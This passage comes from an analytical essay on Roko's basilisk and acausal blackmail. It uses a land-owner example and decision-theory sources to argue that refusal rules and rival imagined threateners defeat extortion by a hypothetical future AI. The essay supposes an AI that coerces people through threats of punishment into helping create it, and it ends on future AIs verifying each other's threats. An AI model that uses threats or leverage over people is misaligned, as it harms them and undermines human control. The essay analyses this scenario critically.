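A person who has never heard of refusal rules, or who doubts she could keep one, still has the protection of the other three.

### Could Bob commit to ignoring refusals?

The refusal argument assumes that Bob is a responsive threatener. In *Todays xkcd*, a 2014 LessWrong discussion of a comic strip that mentioned the basilisk, one participant advised refusing any blackmailer who knows you have decided to refuse. Another, Jiro, asked how that would work if the blackmailers had committed to blackmail even when they gained nothing by it, since such a commitment would make their threats more effective.

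Suppose many people own woods like Alice's and 5% of them would pay. If Bob leaves alone everyone who would refuse, he earns an average of $5,000 per owner. If he instead fells the wood of everyone who refuses, he earns the same $5,000 but spends $9,500, for a loss of $4,500. The harsher policy is better for him only if it raises the share who pay from 5% to about 14%. For that to happen, the extra 9% must learn of his policy before they write their wills, which they could do only by working out the program of someone who doesn't exist. Jiro's objection therefore succeeds only if people know Bob in detail, and they don't.

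The objection would be harder to answer if Alice did have that knowledge. RationalWiki's article quotes Yudkowsky as saying that, on his decision theories, "rational agents ignore blackmail threats (and meta-blackmail threats and so on)". On this view, Alice's rule also covers a threat to punish her for having the rule, so Bob gains nothing by committing to ignore the rule. But Bob could say the same about her rule. Yudkowsky's reply describes how a rational agent should behave but doesn't prove that every rational agent would behave that way.

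Critics also doubt that people can bind themselves reliably. Alice may resolve to refuse and then give in, as many families and governments have done. But those families had a ransom note and a relative in danger, whereas Alice will never receive any sign that Bob exists. Schwarz's complaint that it is insane to refuse once the blackmailer has written therefore does not apply to her. Her unreliability is also a problem for Bob, because if she cannot make her decisions follow a fixed rule, she can hardly make them follow the program of a machine she has never seen.

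Another participant in the 2014 discussion, wedrifid, pointed out that Alice and Bob are not the only people involved. Others might give in and help create Bob, which might make it useful for him to harm those who refused. A rule against paying kidnappers has a similar gap if a rich uncle is willing to pay. But Bob's other supporters also decided before he existed. Punishing Alice could have influenced them only if they had worked out in advance that he would do it, which requires the same knowledge of his program. And people who want a powerful AI don't have to build one that punishes anyone. Yudkowsky wrote that if he expected some design to behave that way, he would build a different AI.

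### Threateners with opposite demands

Even if Alice wanted to give in, she would have to choose whom to obey. Suppose she can also imagine Carol, another possible manager of her land, who will fell the wood if Alice leaves money to Bob. If Alice thinks each has a 2% chance of existing and carrying out the threat, paying Bob costs her $100,000 and still leaves a 2% chance that the wood will be felled.

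A reply in *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, an online discussion, compares this to a standard objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is so great. There are many possible gods, and pleasing one may offend another. Similarly, it is easy to imagine many future agents who would punish people for failing to pursue different goals. The reply adds that an agent who took such threats seriously would be busy placating its own imagined punishers, and would probably not spend resources punishing people who died long ago.

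The probabilities need not cancel exactly. An agent who wants people to help create it may seem more likely than one who wants the opposite. If Alice puts Bob at 3% and Carol at 2%, paying Bob reduces the danger by one percentage point. That reduction is worth $10,000 to her, but paying costs $100,000. If she valued the wood at $100,000,000, the reduction would be worth $1,000,000 and paying would look sensible. But if the true figures were reversed, paying would increase the danger by the same amount, and she has no evidence for deciding which figures are right.

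If Alice gives in to whichever imagined threatener seems most likely to exist, any agent that can foresee this also has a reason to make demands of her, including demands that conflict with Bob's. A policy of refusing all such demands would leave these agents with nothing to gain from her, and she could adopt it without deciding which of them is most likely to exist.

### The missing proof

Nobody has proved that UDT or related theories resist all blackmail, or formally shown that they give in to it or in what circumstances they would. Yudkowsky called ignoring blackmail the obvious solution, but said a formal proof would have to wait for a better worked-out theory. According to LessWrong's article, nobody has yet defined a blackmail-free equilibrium, a stable state in which agents trade with one another but blackmail doesn't pay. The article also regards UDT as not fully formalised, and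 suggests that if UDT turned out to be vulnerable to blackmail, this would be a reason to look for a better theory.

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares make a more limited claim for FDT. They say that "so far as we know" it is reflectively stable in fair problems, meaning an agent who follows it would not want to switch to another theory. An agent could have no wish to switch and still meet a threatener whom its theory recommends paying.

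Existing results, such as proof-searching UDT's refusal in counterfactual blackmail, cover cases that specify in advance whom the threatener will attack. A general proof would have to allow for threateners who choose their commitments by reasoning about the target's commitments while the target reasons about theirs, so it could not take the threatener's behaviour as given.

It would also need a way to tell threats from offers. Many trades depend on an agent's ability to keep a promise when it would gain more by breaking it, but the same ability lets the agent carry out a threat that leaves it worse off.

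UDT's recommendation depends on the agent's starting beliefs, so a theorem could at most show that agents with certain starting beliefs resist certain kinds of threateners.

A person today is safe from Bob even without such a theorem, because she doesn't know his program. A reader of Raemon's post agrees that extortion of this kind probably doesn't work between AIs and humans, but worries that this argument will no longer apply once advanced AI systems exist. Two such systems might be able to read each other's programs and check whether a threat was sincere. If both also reasoned non-causally, the target's refusal would be the only one of the four obstacles left, and nobody has proved that it would be enough.
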